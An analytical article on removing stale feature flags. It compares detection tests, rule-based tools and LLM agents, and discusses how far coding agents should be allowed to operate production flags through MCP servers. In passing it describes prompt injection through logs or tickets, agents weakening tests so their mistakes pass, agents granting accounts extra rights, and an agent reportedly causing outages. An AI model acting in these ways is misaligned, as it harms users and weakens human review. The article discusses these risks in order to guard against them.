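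Removing a flag is also more work than it looks. *Automating Feature Flag Cleanup at Scale with Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) puts it at one to two hours per flag at the food-delivery company DoorDash, where even a simple on/off flag can mean editing 3 to 20 files. The flag's creator may have moved to another team, and whoever takes over the code may not know if anyone still needs the off path. Engineers are rarely blamed for leaving a useless flag in place, but deleting code that turns out to matter causes a visible failure. *An Extended Model of Software Configuration* (Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams, 2022) notes that developers know removal matters but use clean-up practices less than any other flag practices.

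### Testing for staleness

A program can't determine from the code whether a team has settled a decision, so automated tests use something easier to measure, such as the flag's age, last evaluation or rollout state. Each test produces different errors. The cutoffs in this table are only examples.

| Test | What it wrongly reports as stale | What it misses |
|---|---|---|
| Age: someone created the flag more than 90 days ago | Permanent kill switches and customer permissions | A release that reached everyone within a week of the flag's creation |
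| Last evaluation: no program has evaluated the flag for 30 days | Flags in rarely used code | A finished release flag that every request still checks |
| Rollout state: all users have had the same value for 30 days | A kill switch that nobody has needed | An abandoned experiment still at 50% |

Hoyos and colleagues provide evidence on the first kind of mistake. They looked up the purpose of 103 flags that had stayed in the code for more than 49 weeks. Developers had meant 64% of them to be long-term and 19% to be short-term, and the purpose of the rest was unclear. An age test with a 49-week cutoff would have wrongly reported nearly two-thirds of these flags as stale.

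The time a flag was last evaluated can mislead when another flag controls whether it is checked. Schröder, Kevic and colleagues (2022), in *Discovering Feature Flag Interdependencies in Microsoft Office*, give an example in which a program checks a dark-mode flag only if the new-design flag is on. While the new design is off, the dark-mode flag appears unused, but turning the new design on would bring it back into use. Microsoft's evaluation logs also sometimes lose entries. Checking when flags were last evaluated is better for finding flags whose guard is already gone than for finding old code to delete, because a finished release flag is still evaluated whenever its guard runs.

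Rollout state is the best of the three for finding finished releases, but a kill switch that is on for everyone looks the same as a finished release. The team therefore has to record each flag's purpose when creating it.

DoorDash combines several conditions. Its test reports a flag as stale if:

1. nobody has modified it for 90 days,
2. the code still refers to it,
3. nobody has marked it as archived or retired, and
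4. it isn't on a list of exceptions.

Counting from the last modification avoids reporting a flag as stale during a long, active rollout. The list of exceptions can protect kill switches if someone remembers to add them. But the test doesn't check rollout state. A flag that has sat at 30% for 90 days counts as stale even though nobody has decided what to do with the feature. A small edit to a finished flag also restarts the 90 days. An engineer therefore has to confirm which behavior to keep before anyone removes the flag.

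### How many flags build up

In May 2026, 1,659 of DoorDash's more than 56,000 flags (about 3%) were stale by the company's test, spread over about 623 code repositories. Removing the stale ones by hand would take roughly 1,700 to 3,300 hours. DoorDash also creates about 2,300 new flags each month, enough to match its whole inventory in about two years. Chandratre and Datar write that the backlog grows faster than teams can clear it, but they don't give a removal rate, so it's unclear how fast it grows.

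*Feature Toggle Dynamics in Large-Scale Systems* (Tërnava, 2026) covers a longer record from two large open-source projects: Kubernetes, which manages software across many machines, and GitLab, a platform for developing software. Tërnava used a script to search each project's history for changes that added or removed a flag's definition, then checked ten randomly chosen flags from each project by hand.

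| | Kubernetes | GitLab |
|---|---|---|
| Period studied | 8 years 7 months | 5 years 1 month |
| Flags added | 603 | 3,442 |
| Flags removed | 448 | 3,038 |
| Active flags, August 2025 | 155 | 403 |
| Median lifespan | 734 days | 185 days |
| Lines of code per active flag | about 64,000 | about 12,000 |

The medians come from a survival analysis, which includes flags that are still in the code. Averaging only the removed flags gives 472 days for Kubernetes and 166 for GitLab, but these figures are too low because they leave out the longest-lasting flags.

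Flags last for different lengths of time in Kubernetes and GitLab, largely because the projects release software at different rates. Kubernetes takes a new feature through several stages over successive releases, while GitLab releases every month. Tërnava calculates that flags last about six release cycles in both, so a six-month-old flag may be overdue at one company and normal at another.

Code reorganizations inflate some of the counts. When Kubernetes developers sorted their flags alphabetically in April 2022, the script recorded 112 additions and 123 removals, although most of those flags had only moved within a file. A syntax change in 2019 affected 65 flags, and another sorting in 2025 affected 34. If the totals include all of these changes, about 211 of the 603 additions weren't new flags. Subtracting 211 from both totals leaves 392 additions and 237 removals, which lowers the share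 of flags removed from 74% to about 60%.

Tërnava says the moves hardly affect the lifespans because moved flags keep their original creation dates. But the lifespan breakdown covers 447 removed Kubernetes flags, almost the full inflated count, so some moves may have ended a flag's recorded life early. If so, the true median would be longer than 734 days.

Tërnava's average of about 79 more flags a year at GitLab also needs correcting, because it mostly reflects the second half of 2020. Active flags rose from 1 to 335 in those months, largely because the project moved 222 existing flags into its main code at once. From then until August 2025 the count rose to 403, or about 15 a year, so GitLab has come close to removing flags as fast as it adds them.

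Even so, both projects have some flags that nobody seems likely to remove. Eight in Kubernetes and 25 in GitLab have already lasted longer than any flag their project has removed. One Kubernetes flag controls a feature that has been in its earliest test stage since 2019.

### Earlier estimates of flag lifespans

Meinicke, Hoyos and colleagues studied 7,593 flags in 100 open-source projects for their 2020 paper *Capture the Feature Flag*. They estimated from a survival curve that developers remove half of all flags within 15 months, but that about 25% last more than eight years, a figure Chandratre and Datar repeat. Some of those long-lived flags may be settings that developers chose to keep rather than flags they forgot, and Meinicke and colleagues warn that outsiders can't always distinguish a temporary flag from a permanent option.

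The 12 Python projects that Hoyos and colleagues examined cleaned up faster, removing 75% of flag components (pieces of flag code, such as a single check) within 49 weeks. But in two of the projects, the median component lasted 245 and 346 weeks. In Google Chrome, 53% of release flags remained for more than ten releases, according to a study that Mahdavi-Hezaveh and colleagues summarize. These studies count different things, so they can't show whether teams have become better at removing flags.

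### Do coding agents add flags faster?

Nobody seems to have measured whether coding agents are making flags accumulate faster. Tërnava suggests that AI-assisted development may increase the number of flags but presents no data on this. Chandratre and Datar don't report how many of DoorDash's 2,300 monthly flags came from agents and how many from people.

Agents produce so many changes that the number of flags in a codebase could plausibly grow. According to *What Will Replace Pull Requests?* (2026), GitHub reported that agents were opening more than 17 million pull requests a month in June 2026. If a team merges three times as many changes and puts the same share behind flags, it creates three times as many flags. But agents might put a smaller share of changes behind flags, or remove old flags as they go.

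A study could settle this by comparing the flags added and removed per 100 merged changes, with separate counts for agents and people. Such a study may become harder because some projects are closing pull requests to outsiders or turning them off completely, which removes them from the records researchers normally use.

### What the combinations cost

Each flag in the code doubles the number of possible settings. For n independent on/off flags:

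number of combinations = 2 × 2 × … × 2 = 2ⁿ

Three flags allow 8 combinations, 10 allow 1,024 and 30 allow more than a billion. Schröder and colleagues say that Microsoft Office's 12,000 active flags would require about 72 million combinations to test, but that is the number of pairs of flags (12,000 × 11,999 ÷ 2). The number of possible combinations of all 12,000 flags has more than 3,600 digits.

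Most flag combinations never occur. Production uses only a few at any time, and many others would make no sense, such as an unfinished feature being on while the feature it depends on is off. Most flags also don't affect one another. For example, the flag for the shop's search page doesn't affect the one for its invoices, so the team can test them separately. *On the Interaction of Feature Toggles* found that only 7% of flags in five open-source projects interacted with another flag, although interactions tended to increase over time.

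Even a small percentage can cause trouble in a large program. Microsoft Office has hundreds of interdependent flags. Schröder and colleagues, most of whom worked at Microsoft, had often seen untested interactions between flags cause unwanted behavior.

Here is how it might happen at the shop. The new checkout reached all customers in January, and the team left its flag in the code. In March, the team released the new delivery prices, which include a currency:

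```
const price = flags.isOn("new-delivery-prices", user, false)
  ? newDeliveryPrice(order)     // { amount: 4.99, currency: "USD" }
  : oldDeliveryPrice(order);    // 4.99

return flags.isOn("new-checkout", user, false)
  ? newCheckout(order, price)   // accepts both forms
  : oldCheckout(order, price);  // accepts only a number
```

Two flags give four combinations:

| New checkout | New delivery prices | When customers used it | Result |
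|---|---|---|---|
| Off | Off | Before January | Worked at the time |
| On | Off | January to March | Worked |
| On | On | Since March | Works |
| Off | On | Never | The old checkout can't add up the total |

The shop gets the last combination if someone turns off the new checkout today. Testing one build with all flags off and another with all flags on, as GitHub does, wouldn't reveal the fault, because both combinations work.

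To prepare for a switch-off, the team can test the current production settings, and then test them again with each active flag turned off one at a time. For ten flags, that takes 11 tests instead of the 1,024 needed to cover every combination. These tests don't cover turning off two flags together, so the team should also test any pairs it might need to reverse at the same time. Each stale flag adds at least one more test, of code that nobody wants to run.

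### When the old path no longer works

Turning off both flags at the shop would restore a combination that worked last year, but the code around it has changed since then. Suppose a developer changes the tax function in May so that it needs the customer's address, then updates the new checkout and tries it out. The old checkout still calls the function without an address, but nobody sees an error because no customer runs that code. Automated tests of the old checkout won't catch the fault either if they have been removed or use a simplified stand-in for the tax function.

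Konrad Niemiec, a former employee of the startup Sisu, described a real case of this kind to SD Times in 2024. He said the company tried to roll back a new feature for one of its largest customers but turned off the wrong flag, which sent the customer into a stale code path and caused "a big issue." Niemiec now runs a company that sells a feature flag tool, and his appears to be the only published account. He didn't say when it happened, what went wrong in the old code or how long the problem lasted.

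Still, the case shows how a stale flag can interfere with a reversal. If Sisu had removed the old path and its guard, turning off that flag would have changed nothing. The engineers would have seen that the new feature was still running and looked for the right flag. Because the old path remained, their attempt to help the customer caused a second problem. Knight Capital's engineers had also made things worse by returning to old code during an emergency.

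Having many stale flags also makes the right flag harder to find. An engineer may spend ten minutes comparing `checkout-v2`, `new-checkout` and `checkout-redesign` before turning anything off.

Mahdavi-Hezaveh, Fatima and Williams describe a study of 949 open-source repositories in which defects took longer to fix after the projects adopted flags. The study didn't confirm that flags caused the slowdown, and it didn't isolate the effect of stale flags.

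### Do preventive rules work?

Hoyos and colleagues surveyed 61 practitioners, and 77% said they remove flags once a feature is stable in production. Someone has to judge when a feature is stable, so many teams add a firmer rule, such as an expiry date, a removal task or a limit on the number of flags.

Kubernetes developers note a flag's planned removal in a comment next to its definition. For example, one flag is marked for removal in version 1.36. Even so, half of the project's flags last two years or more. The dates may still help, because the project's release stages are slow by design and Tërnava doesn't compare flags with and without dates. People can ignore a comment, so a date that makes an automated check fail should be more effective, though this seems untested. The date should never change the flag's value, because that would switch users to another code path on a day when nobody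 may be watching.

The evidence that removal tasks help is weak. Meinicke and colleagues found that a linked issue (an entry in the project's task list) had a negligible effect on how long flags lasted. But they identified linked issues by looking for numbers such as "(#123)" in descriptions of code changes, and these may refer to ordinary pull requests instead of reminders. DoorDash runs a daily check that creates a task for each stale flag and assigns it to the flag's creator. The company still had 1,659 stale flags, but without figures from before the tasks began, we can't tell whether the tasks helped.

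Ownership looks more promising. After adjusting for project size and differences between projects, Meinicke and colleagues found that flags removed by their creators lasted 189 days less on average than flags removed by someone else. But the cause may run the other way, since the longer a flag stays, the more likely its creator is to have left before it is removed. The comparison also leaves out flags that nobody had removed. Assigning each flag to a team instead of one person makes sense because the responsibility remains when people leave.

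Periodic clean-ups work for a while. Hoyos and colleagues describe earlier research on Chrome, where a removal campaign temporarily reduced the number of flags, which otherwise grew steadily. About 16% of the practitioners they surveyed said they remove flags during regular audits.

The strictest proposal is "one in, one out," under which a developer must remove an old flag before adding a new one. Tërnava recommends it for projects that gain five or more flags a month, but hasn't tested it. GitLab meets that threshold, with an average gain of 6.5 flags a month. But that average includes the first half-year, when the project moved its existing flags into the main code. Without those months, the average is about 1.2, which Tërnava classes as sustainable. A team should therefore calculate its rate from recent months.

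At DoorDash, the rule would require developers to remove 2,300 flags a month, which would take 2,300 to 4,600 hours by hand. The total would stay constant, but the most dangerous flags might remain because developers could meet the quota by deleting the easiest ones. A developer in a hurry might also delete a useful kill switch to make room, or release a risky change without a flag.

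## How stale flags are removed, by rules and by agents

All the shop's customers now get the new delivery prices, but every price request still passes through the flag. To remove the flag, someone replaces the check with the value it has in production and deletes the code that can no longer run. Using the wrong value would bring back the old behavior for everyone, which is more dangerous than leaving some of the old code behind, since leftover code usually does nothing.

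### One removal, step by step

Here are the function and its tests before the removal:

```
// delivery.js
function deliveryPrice(order, user) {
  if (flags.isOn("new-delivery-prices", user, false)) {
    return newDeliveryPrice(order);
  }
  return oldDeliveryPrice(order);
}

// delivery.test.js
test("new prices when the flag is on", () => { ... });
test("old prices when the flag is off", () => { ... });
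```

1. Find every reference to the flag. A text search finds this guard, but other code may read the flag through a constant or a helper function, or may be in another repository.
2. Look up the value in production. The `false` in the guard is only the fallback. The flag service has the flag on for all customers, so the new function wins.
3. Keep the winning branch and delete the other, along with `oldDeliveryPrice` if nothing else calls it.
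4. Repair the tests. The test for the old prices goes, and the other one no longer needs to set the flag.
5. Deploy the change to every machine.
6. Confirm that no program still evaluates the flag, then archive its record in the flag service and eventually delete it.

The function that remains is short:

```
function deliveryPrice(order) {
  return newDeliveryPrice(order);
}
```

The function no longer needs `user`, so every function that calls it has to stop passing that value. Some of those callers may have accepted `user` only to pass it on, and then their own callers need the same edit. A small removal can therefore require edits in many files.

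### If the record goes first

Suppose an engineer deletes the flag's record while the guard is still in the code. LaunchDarkly returns the fallback value when a program requests a deleted flag, and Vercel's flag service does the same for an archived one. The shop's fallback is `false`, so every customer would return to the old prices at once.

| Value in production | Fallback in the code | Effect of deleting the record first |
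|---|---|---|
| On | Off | Everyone returns to the old behavior |
| On | On | None |
| Off, because the team abandoned the feature | Off | None |
| Off, because the team abandoned the feature | On | Everyone gets the abandoned feature |

Finished releases often match the first row, because their fallback usually leads to the off path. A team can look for mismatches beforehand. For example, LaunchDarkly customers can export evaluation data that includes the fallback and compare the fallback with the live value. Archiving a flag before deleting it also helps, because a team can restore an archived flag but not a deleted one.

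Cloudflare recommends an extra step for its own flag service. The team makes the winning variant the default, and later disables the flag and watches for unexpected behavior before changing the code. This is a useful test of removing the flag if a disabled flag returns the winning value, but in a service where it returns the old value, disabling the flag would send everyone back to the old path.

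The record also has to outlast any version the team might roll back to. Say the shop deploys the removal on Monday and deletes the record on Tuesday. On Wednesday, an unrelated fault forces a rollback to last week's version, which still contains the guard. The guard gets `false`, and customers see the old prices. Keeping the record for a few more weeks would have prevented this with little effort.

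### Piranha and its successor

Uber built Piranha, the best-known tool for removing flags by fixed rules. It takes a flag's name, its winning value and its owner as input (Barik, Ramanathan and Sridharan, 2020, *Introducing Piranha*). Piranha turns the code into a syntax tree, which represents the program's structure; an `if` statement, for example, has a condition and one or two branches. It then finds the calls that read the flag, replaces them with `true` or `false`, and simplifies the result.

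If the shop had given business customers the new prices early, the condition would shrink like this:

```
if (flags.isOn("new-delivery-prices", user, false) || order.isBusiness) { ... }
if (true || order.isBusiness) { ... }   // insert the production value
if (true) { ... }                       // "true or anything" is true
{ ... }                                 // the condition always holds
```

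A second pass follows variables and helper functions that carry the flag's value. Uber's developers label tests with the flag value they need, so Piranha can delete the tests for the discarded value. Piranha did not handle flags whose values were numbers or text, because they were less common and supporting them would have taken much more work.

Uber ran Piranha weekly and sent each change to the flag's author for review, and a bot reminded authors who didn't respond. By March 2020, the company had used Piranha to remove about 2,000 flags.

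The successor, PolyglotPiranha, arranges its rules in a graph. Each rule has a pattern and a replacement, and each link sets which rule comes next and whether it applies to the same function, the same file or the whole codebase. This lets the tool follow one flag through code in several languages. It is also faster than the original because it doesn't have to build the program first. *A Lightweight Polyglot Code Transformation Language* (Ketkar, Ramos and colleagues, 2024) reports an average of about 10 seconds per flag in a test on 24 flags, compared with nearly seven minutes for the original.

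Between April and November 2023, PolyglotPiranha opened 4,701 pull requests to remove flags at Uber, and about 58% passed all automated checks. Engineers merged 1,431 of them, 76% without edits. Nobody had acted on almost 3,000 of the others, and 1,410 that passed every check were still waiting for review. By then, flag removal was limited by reviewers' attention, and faster editing would not have changed that.

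Reviewers also abandoned 182 of the 1,727 pull requests they acted on, about a tenth, because the flag was still in use. These failures came from errors in the list of stale flags, not from the editing.

Ketkar and colleagues examined 233 of the pull requests that failed the automated checks. In 171 of them, the tool had left the cleanup unfinished, so a test failed or a checker found leftover code. In 23, it had deleted too much and the program no longer compiled. In another 28, the code read flags in ways that broke Uber's coding guidelines and that the tool, by design, doesn't support. Rules of this kind work best when a company's code reads flags in a uniform way.

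### Flags behind several layers

DoorDash reads its flags through three layers of code. In the shop's program, the same arrangement might look like this:

```
// keys.js
const NEW_PRICES = "new-delivery-prices";

// pricing-flags.js
class PricingFlags {
  constructor(client) { this.client = client; }
  useNewPrices(user) { return this.client.isOn(NEW_PRICES, user, false); }
}

// delivery.js
class Delivery {
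  constructor(pricingFlags) { this.flags = pricingFlags; }
  price(order, user) {
    if (this.flags.useNewPrices(user)) return newDeliveryPrice(order);
    return oldDeliveryPrice(order);
  }
}
```

A search for the flag's name finds only the first file, and a search for the constant leads to the second. To connect the second file to the `if` statement in the third, a tool has to determine that `this.flags` is a `PricingFlags` object, which another part of the program supplies at run time through dependency injection.

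Chandratre and Datar conclude that both versions of Piranha are "structurally inapplicable" at DoorDash, which is probably too strong. The original version follows some helper functions, and its successor finds a function's callers by matching its name and number of arguments, so it might well find `useNewPrices(user)` here. Ketkar and colleagues acknowledge that this matching becomes unreliable when several classes have functions with the same name. The DoorDash paper reports no trial of either tool on the company's code, so nobody knows how many of the company's flags rule-based tools could have removed.

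Chandratre and Datar also warn that a tool that reads only source code may keep the wrong flag value. Uber's pipeline avoids this risk too, because it gets each flag's intended value from the flag management system.

### DoorDash's removal agents

DoorDash uses one agent to investigate stale flags and others to edit the code. The investigating agent runs on Anthropic's Claude Sonnet 4.6. It looks up each flag's rollout percentage and winning value in the company's experimentation platform, searches the code for references, and reports a proposed value and the affected files.

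An engineer must confirm the flag's final value before any code changes. If the team abandoned a feature and its flag is at 0%, the old path is clearly the one to keep. *Automating Feature-Flag Cleanup at Scale with a Multi-Agent LLM System* (Chandratre and Datar, 2026) gives a harder example, an experiment that reached 60% of users before the team abandoned it. Either value would change the behavior for some users, so the engineer has to decide whether to finish the rollout, reverse it or leave the flag alone.

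A separate agent, running on Claude Opus 4.6, then removes each confirmed flag. It works in its own copy of the repository's files, called a git worktree. In early trials without separate copies, agents edited the same files at the same time and produced corrupted changes. Up to four agents can work on one repository at once, and each has an hour to finish.

The agent edits the code and its tests, builds the program, and runs the tests. It also runs a code checker and is supposed to confirm that the tests cover at least 95% of the changed lines. If a check fails, the agent tries to fix the problem and reruns the checks. When they pass, it opens a pull request and assigns it to the flag's owner.

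### Results on 50 flags

Chandratre and Datar evaluated the system's 50 most recent removals as of April 14, 2026, all in Kotlin code. Engineers accepted 31 pull requests without changes and 14 after a revision. In the other five cases, an engineer had to make significant corrections.

| Complexity | Flags | Accepted at once | Accepted after revision | Failed | Average time | Average cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
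| Simple | 6 | 6 | 0 | 0 | 7.5 min | $2.69 |
| Medium | 18 | 14 | 3 | 1 | 10.4 min | $3.46 |
| Complex | 26 | 11 | 11 | 4 | 17.7 min | $6.20 |
| All | 50 | 31 | 14 | 5 | 13.8 min | $4.79 |

A simple removal involved one on/off check in one or two files. Complex removals involved nested conditions, dependencies across files, flags with values other than on and off, or large changes to tests. Chandratre and Datar labeled the removals simple or complex after they were done, which could have made the pattern look neater than it was.

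Removing all 1,659 of DoorDash's stale flags would cost about $8,000 in model fees, at the average cost per flag. If a tenth of the attempts failed, engineers would have to finish about 166 removals themselves and review the rest. The labor saved is uncertain because the average of 13.8 minutes covers only the agent's work, and the estimate of one to two hours for a manual removal comes from engineers' experience rather than measurement.

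In all five failures, the agent removed most of the dead code but missed one or two links in a long chain of functions that passed a value through different files. The `user` value at the shop passed through a similar but shorter chain. The type of flag and the number of files didn't explain which removals failed.

The paper gives two accounts of why 14 pull requests needed revision. Both attribute six to tests that covered too few of the changed lines. The first attributes the other eight to dead code that the agent missed. The second, which breaks the cases down by complexity, attributes two of those eight to leftover variables and six to incorrect changes to tests. The company's later blog post repeats only the first account.

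The discrepancy matters because Chandratre and Datar describe the system's limit as "one of completeness, not correctness," which covers missing a dead variable but not changing a test incorrectly. An agent that weakens a test while editing the code can also hide its own mistake, since the tests must pass before the pull request is opened.

### No regressions observed

Chandratre and Datar report that they observed no bugs or regressions from any of the 50 removals. This is encouraging, but a sample of 50 can't rule out a modest failure rate. If each removal had an independent probability p of causing a fault, the chance of seeing none in 50 would be:

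(1 − p)⁵⁰

This equals 5% when p is about 5.8%, so a true rate of almost 6% is just compatible with the result by the usual standard. At that rate, removing all 1,659 stale flags would produce nearly 100 faulty removals.

The cases also come from one company, and the people who built the system assessed them. They don't state how long they watched the changed code or how they looked for faults. Because they chose the most recent removals, some may have been in production for only a few weeks. An incorrect deletion in the code for a yearly tax report would not have shown up by then. The blog post states that the system introduced no bugs, but the paper claims only that none were observed.

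A better test would follow each merged removal for several months and count the reversals and incidents it led to. It would do the same for removals engineers make by hand, since they make mistakes too.

### Removal agents at other companies

Atlassian, which makes the Jira task tracker, is the only other company in this group to have published success counts. One of its teams first tried general prompts, but correcting the agent's work often took longer than removing the flag by hand. The team then wrote instructions for its own codebase, based on an earlier manual removal, and five of nine pull requests needed no edits. After each failure, an engineer explained the mistake and had the agent revise the instructions. With the revised instructions, eight of nine pull requests needed no edits, though Atlassian doesn't say whether these were for nine new flags.

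By the time of its report, the Atlassian team had removed 29 of 31 flags without an engineer's intervention. That share is much higher than DoorDash's 31 of 50, but Atlassian doesn't describe how difficult its flags were, and it counts results from a single team. In the one failure among the nine, the agent missed some logic that no test covered, so passing tests couldn't have exposed the mistake. This is another reason to be careful with DoorDash's result.

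Atlassian's team also removes only one stale flag at a time. An automated check runs every hour and starts the next removal only if none are unfinished. This avoids conflicts between changes to the same files and spreads out the reviews, which would have helped with the backlog at Uber.

At Google, tests were the hardest part of removing stale flags. *How is Google using AI for internal code migrations?* (Nikolov, Codecasa and colleagues, 2025) describes a system based on the company's Gemini model. Google already had a rule-based tool for C++, but it missed some cases. Developers often give a flag a slightly different name in tests, so a text search doesn't find it. Gemini first marks the matching test variable with a comment, then deletes the flag from the code and tests together. Tests that combine several flags remain difficult for both Gemini and people. The paper gives no success rate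 for flags.

Duolingo, the language-learning company, used OpenAI's Codex command-line tool to build an agent that removes stale flags. It had a prototype in about a day and a production version in about a week. At the time of its report, the agent's pull requests went to engineers with "no real validation," and Duolingo was still working on running tests before sending them. The report doesn't give a success rate.

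*How We Used AI to Clean Up 200+ Feature Flags* (Hagoel, 2026) describes a similar Relevance AI tool that opens draft pull requests and is free for others to use. The title refers to the 200 or more flags in the company's code, and Hagoel doesn't say how many of the agent's changes engineers accepted. Chandratre and Datar say the delivery company Glovo built its system on GitHub Copilot, but they found no quantitative results in Glovo's report.

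### Giving up the quick way back

Once the shop removes the flag, it can no longer restore the old delivery prices in seconds. The team would have to revert the removal in version control, review the result and deploy it. Reverting gets harder with time, because later edits to the same lines conflict with the restored code. The team also couldn't try the old prices on 1% of customers first unless it recreated the flag.

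An ordinary estimate of expected harm can help a team decide when to accept this. Let q be the chance that the team will need to reverse the feature in the coming month, h the harm per minute while the fault continues, and k the monthly cost of keeping the flag and testing its off path. The flag is worth keeping while:

q × h × (minutes to reverse by code change − minutes to reverse by flag) > k

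Suppose a serious fault causes 200 failed orders a minute, and reversing it takes one minute with the flag but 30 without it. Removing the flag would then add 5,800 failed orders to each such incident. If the chance of needing a reversal is 2% in the first month after full release, the flag prevents an average of 116 failed orders that month. Six months later, the chance might be 0.05% a month, and the flag would prevent an average of about three. If upkeep costs the shop as much as 20 failed orders a month, the flag is worth keeping in the first month but not six months later.

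Nobody can know q exactly, but some evidence narrows it down. The feature should have served all customers through the events most likely to reveal a fault, such as a big sale and a month-end invoicing run. The team should also use recent deployments, rather than the best case, to estimate how long a code change takes.

The formula applies only while the off path still works. If it has broken, the team should repair it or remove it without waiting.

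Permanent kill switches should be exempt from cleanup, however long they have been on. Barik and colleagues explain that Uber keeps some flags for minor features in its phone apps even after every user has those features, because a bug in one could otherwise crash the whole app. A code fix would help only after users installed an update, which could take days or weeks, so keeping the flag can be worthwhile even if it is very unlikely to be needed.

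Automated removal makes it important to record that exemption. Chandratre and Datar plan to let their system approve low-risk removals without an engineer, such as removing an on/off flag that is on for everyone and has a matching fallback in the code. A kill switch for an established feature can meet both conditions, and its removal could pass every test because the feature would work as before. At DoorDash, the list of exceptions would then be the main protection, so a team should add a kill switch to the list on the day it decides to keep the flag.

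## Which flag operations agents should be allowed to perform in production

An agent that can open a pull request to remove a flag can often operate the flag too. Vendors now let coding agents create, turn on, turn off, and delete flags through MCP servers. A single permission to "manage flags" makes little sense, because a mistake in creating an unused flag does almost no harm, while a mistake in turning one on can affect every customer.

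### What agents can already do

The table compares the tools that PostHog offers agents with those in Flagsmith's *MCP Server*, Datadog's *Feature Flags MCP Server* and ConfigCat's *MCP Server*.

| Service | What an agent can do | Can it delete a flag? | Documented limits |
|---|---|---|---|
| PostHog | Create, change and schedule flags; read each flag's history | Yes, one at a time or in bulk | Read-only mode, filtered tools, logins limited to certain projects, approvals |
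| Flagsmith | Create flags, change their values, edit groups of customers | No tool for it | The login or API key; change requests on paid plans |
| Datadog | Create flags, change them in each environment, replace their targeting | No tool for it | A permission for each tool, approvals |
| ConfigCat | Manage flags, environments, members and permissions; read audit logs | Yes | The permissions of the API credential, approvals |

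Some of these tools can do a lot of damage in one call. PostHog suggests the prompt "Delete all feature flags tagged 'deprecated' in this project," and another PostHog tool can change the tags on up to 500 flags at once. ConfigCat's tools can delete flags, environments and whole products, according to a copy of the company's description in Glama's *ConfigCat MCP Server*.

Datadog's documentation is inconsistent about whether agents can change flags in production. According to its guide, the tool that updates a flag can't change production environments, but the tool reference includes an example prompt that uses the same tool to roll a flag out to 50% of users in production. A team should test the tool on a harmless production flag before relying on either page.

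An agent may also get permissions unrelated to flags. One of ConfigCat's example prompts has the agent invite a new member with administrator permissions, and Flagsmith has a tool for sending invitations with a chosen role. An agent with that access could give another account more rights than the agent has. LaunchDarkly gives an agent every tool unless the team narrows the list. Scalekit's *LaunchDarkly MCP server for AI agents* counts 172 tools, 31 of them destructive.

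### The arguments for and against

When Cloudflare announced its flag service, it argued that people should set the boundaries and let the agent handle the steps within them. The agent deploys its code with the flag off, turns the flag on for itself or a small test group, and uses the feature in production. If the metrics look good, it widens the rollout, and if something breaks, it turns the flag off. Cloudflare's reasoning is that human attention is scarce, and a person needn't approve every stage if the flag limits the harm a bad feature can do.

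Flagsmith's *We Built Our Own MCP Server for Engineers & Release Managers* also describes agents handling a flag's whole lifecycle. In its example, a release manager asks for a 10% trial today and 50% tomorrow at 9 a.m., and the server sets up the rollout, schedules the increase and files a change request. The change request matters because it can bring a person back into the decision.

Unleash's *Using MCP to Control Your Feature Flags*, by contrast, advises teams not to let agents change production flags on their own. The main risk it describes is that an attacker hides instructions in a log file or support ticket that the agent later reads. It cites an audit of 1,899 open-source MCP servers, in which 5.5% were open to "tool poisoning," an attack that reaches the agent through the tools it uses. It also cites research in which attacks succeeded 23% to 41% more often through MCP than through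 other integrations.

These figures are a good reason to be careful about which servers an agent connects to, but they cover MCP servers in general, and neither measures how often agents make bad decisions about flags. Unleash's own server also has a tool that turns a flag on or off in any environment the agent names, according to Glama's *toggle_flag_environment*.

FeatBit, another flag company, would let agents do the preparation and leave production decisions to a release owner. Its *Feature Flag Operations in the IDE* requires production approval even for a kill switch, and rules out unattended rollout increases and deletions.

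According to Unleash's summary, the MCP specification recommends that a person be able to deny a tool call before it runs. This is a weaker safeguard than review by a second person, because a developer who has already approved dozens of calls that afternoon may not look closely at the next one.

All of these companies sell flag services, and several charge extra for approvals. Flagsmith limits change requests to paid plans, and LaunchDarkly lets only Enterprise customers require approval for a whole environment, so a vendor that recommends approvals is often recommending something it sells. Cloudflare similarly gains customers if agents need flags to ship code.

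Independent evidence is scarce on both sides. ZenML's *Feature Flags as LLMOps Infrastructure for Agentic Development Teams* outlines a rollout pattern much like Cloudflare's but doesn't test it. In support of caution, LeadDev's *High-profile AWS outages highlight the risks of AI agents* (2026) relays a Financial Times report that changes by Amazon's Kiro coding agent triggered several AWS outages after engineers gave it minimal oversight. Nobody seems to have compared agents with people at operating production flags, so the case for allowing each operation has to rest on what could go wrong and how easily someone could fix it.

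### Creating, widening and retargeting

Suppose an agent at the online shop is building delivery to parcel lockers behind a new flag, `locker-delivery`.

Creating the flag while it is off is the safest change the agent can make, because nothing changes for customers and archiving the flag undoes it. The worst plausible mistake is picking a name that old code still reads, as happened at Knight Capital. A program can check for that by searching the code's history, so a team can reasonably allow this operation without waiting for more evidence.

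The agent must create the flag turned off, though, because PostHog's creation tool accepts a rollout percentage. PostHog's *Approvals* says a team can require approval for enabling a flag, disabling it, or changing its percentage or conditions, but it doesn't list creating a flag. If the shop has already deployed code that checks `locker-delivery`, an agent that creates the flag at 100% apparently releases the feature to everyone without review.

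Turning the flag on, or widening it, is riskier because it exposes more customers to the new code. At worst, the agent gives everyone a feature that charges them wrongly or corrupts their orders. Lowering the percentage stops new errors within seconds but leaves the existing ones for someone to repair. A fixed ceiling on the percentage limits the damage. If locker delivery also gets 1,000 requests a minute at full exposure, a fault that raises the failure rate by 20 percentage points causes 100 extra failures in ten minutes at 5% exposure. If the shop can tolerate that, it can let the agent choose any percentage up to 5%.

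The ceiling has to cover all of the agent's flags together, however. If agents run 40 separate trials at 5% each, and each flag picks its customers independently, the share of customers in at least one trial is:

1 − 0.95⁴⁰ ≈ 87%

With five trials, the share is about 23%. The team should therefore limit how many trials agents can run at once.

Limiting the size of each rollout increase doesn't limit the total rollout. PostHog gives the example of a policy that requires approval when a rollout grows by more than 20 percentage points. An agent could still go from 0% to 100% without approval in five steps of 20 points. Adding a new group of customers also avoids the policy, because the group has no earlier percentage to compare with the new one. Requiring approval whenever the resulting percentage exceeds 5% covers both cases.

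ZenML's pattern also includes limiting exposure by showing a feature to all users for a few seconds. At the shop, ten seconds would produce about 167 requests, roughly the number a 1% rollout would produce in 17 minutes. This is a quick way to find a severe fault, but it affects customers everywhere at once and would miss anything that takes longer than ten seconds to go wrong, such as a courier rejecting the bookings an hour later.

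Changing a flag's targeting can turn a feature on for everyone, even if the rollout percentage stays the same. Suppose `locker-delivery` is on for 100% of the shop's staff and nobody else. If the agent deletes the condition that restricts it to staff, the flag is on for 100% of customers. PostHog requires approval for this edit only if the approval policy covers all updates, with no percentage condition.

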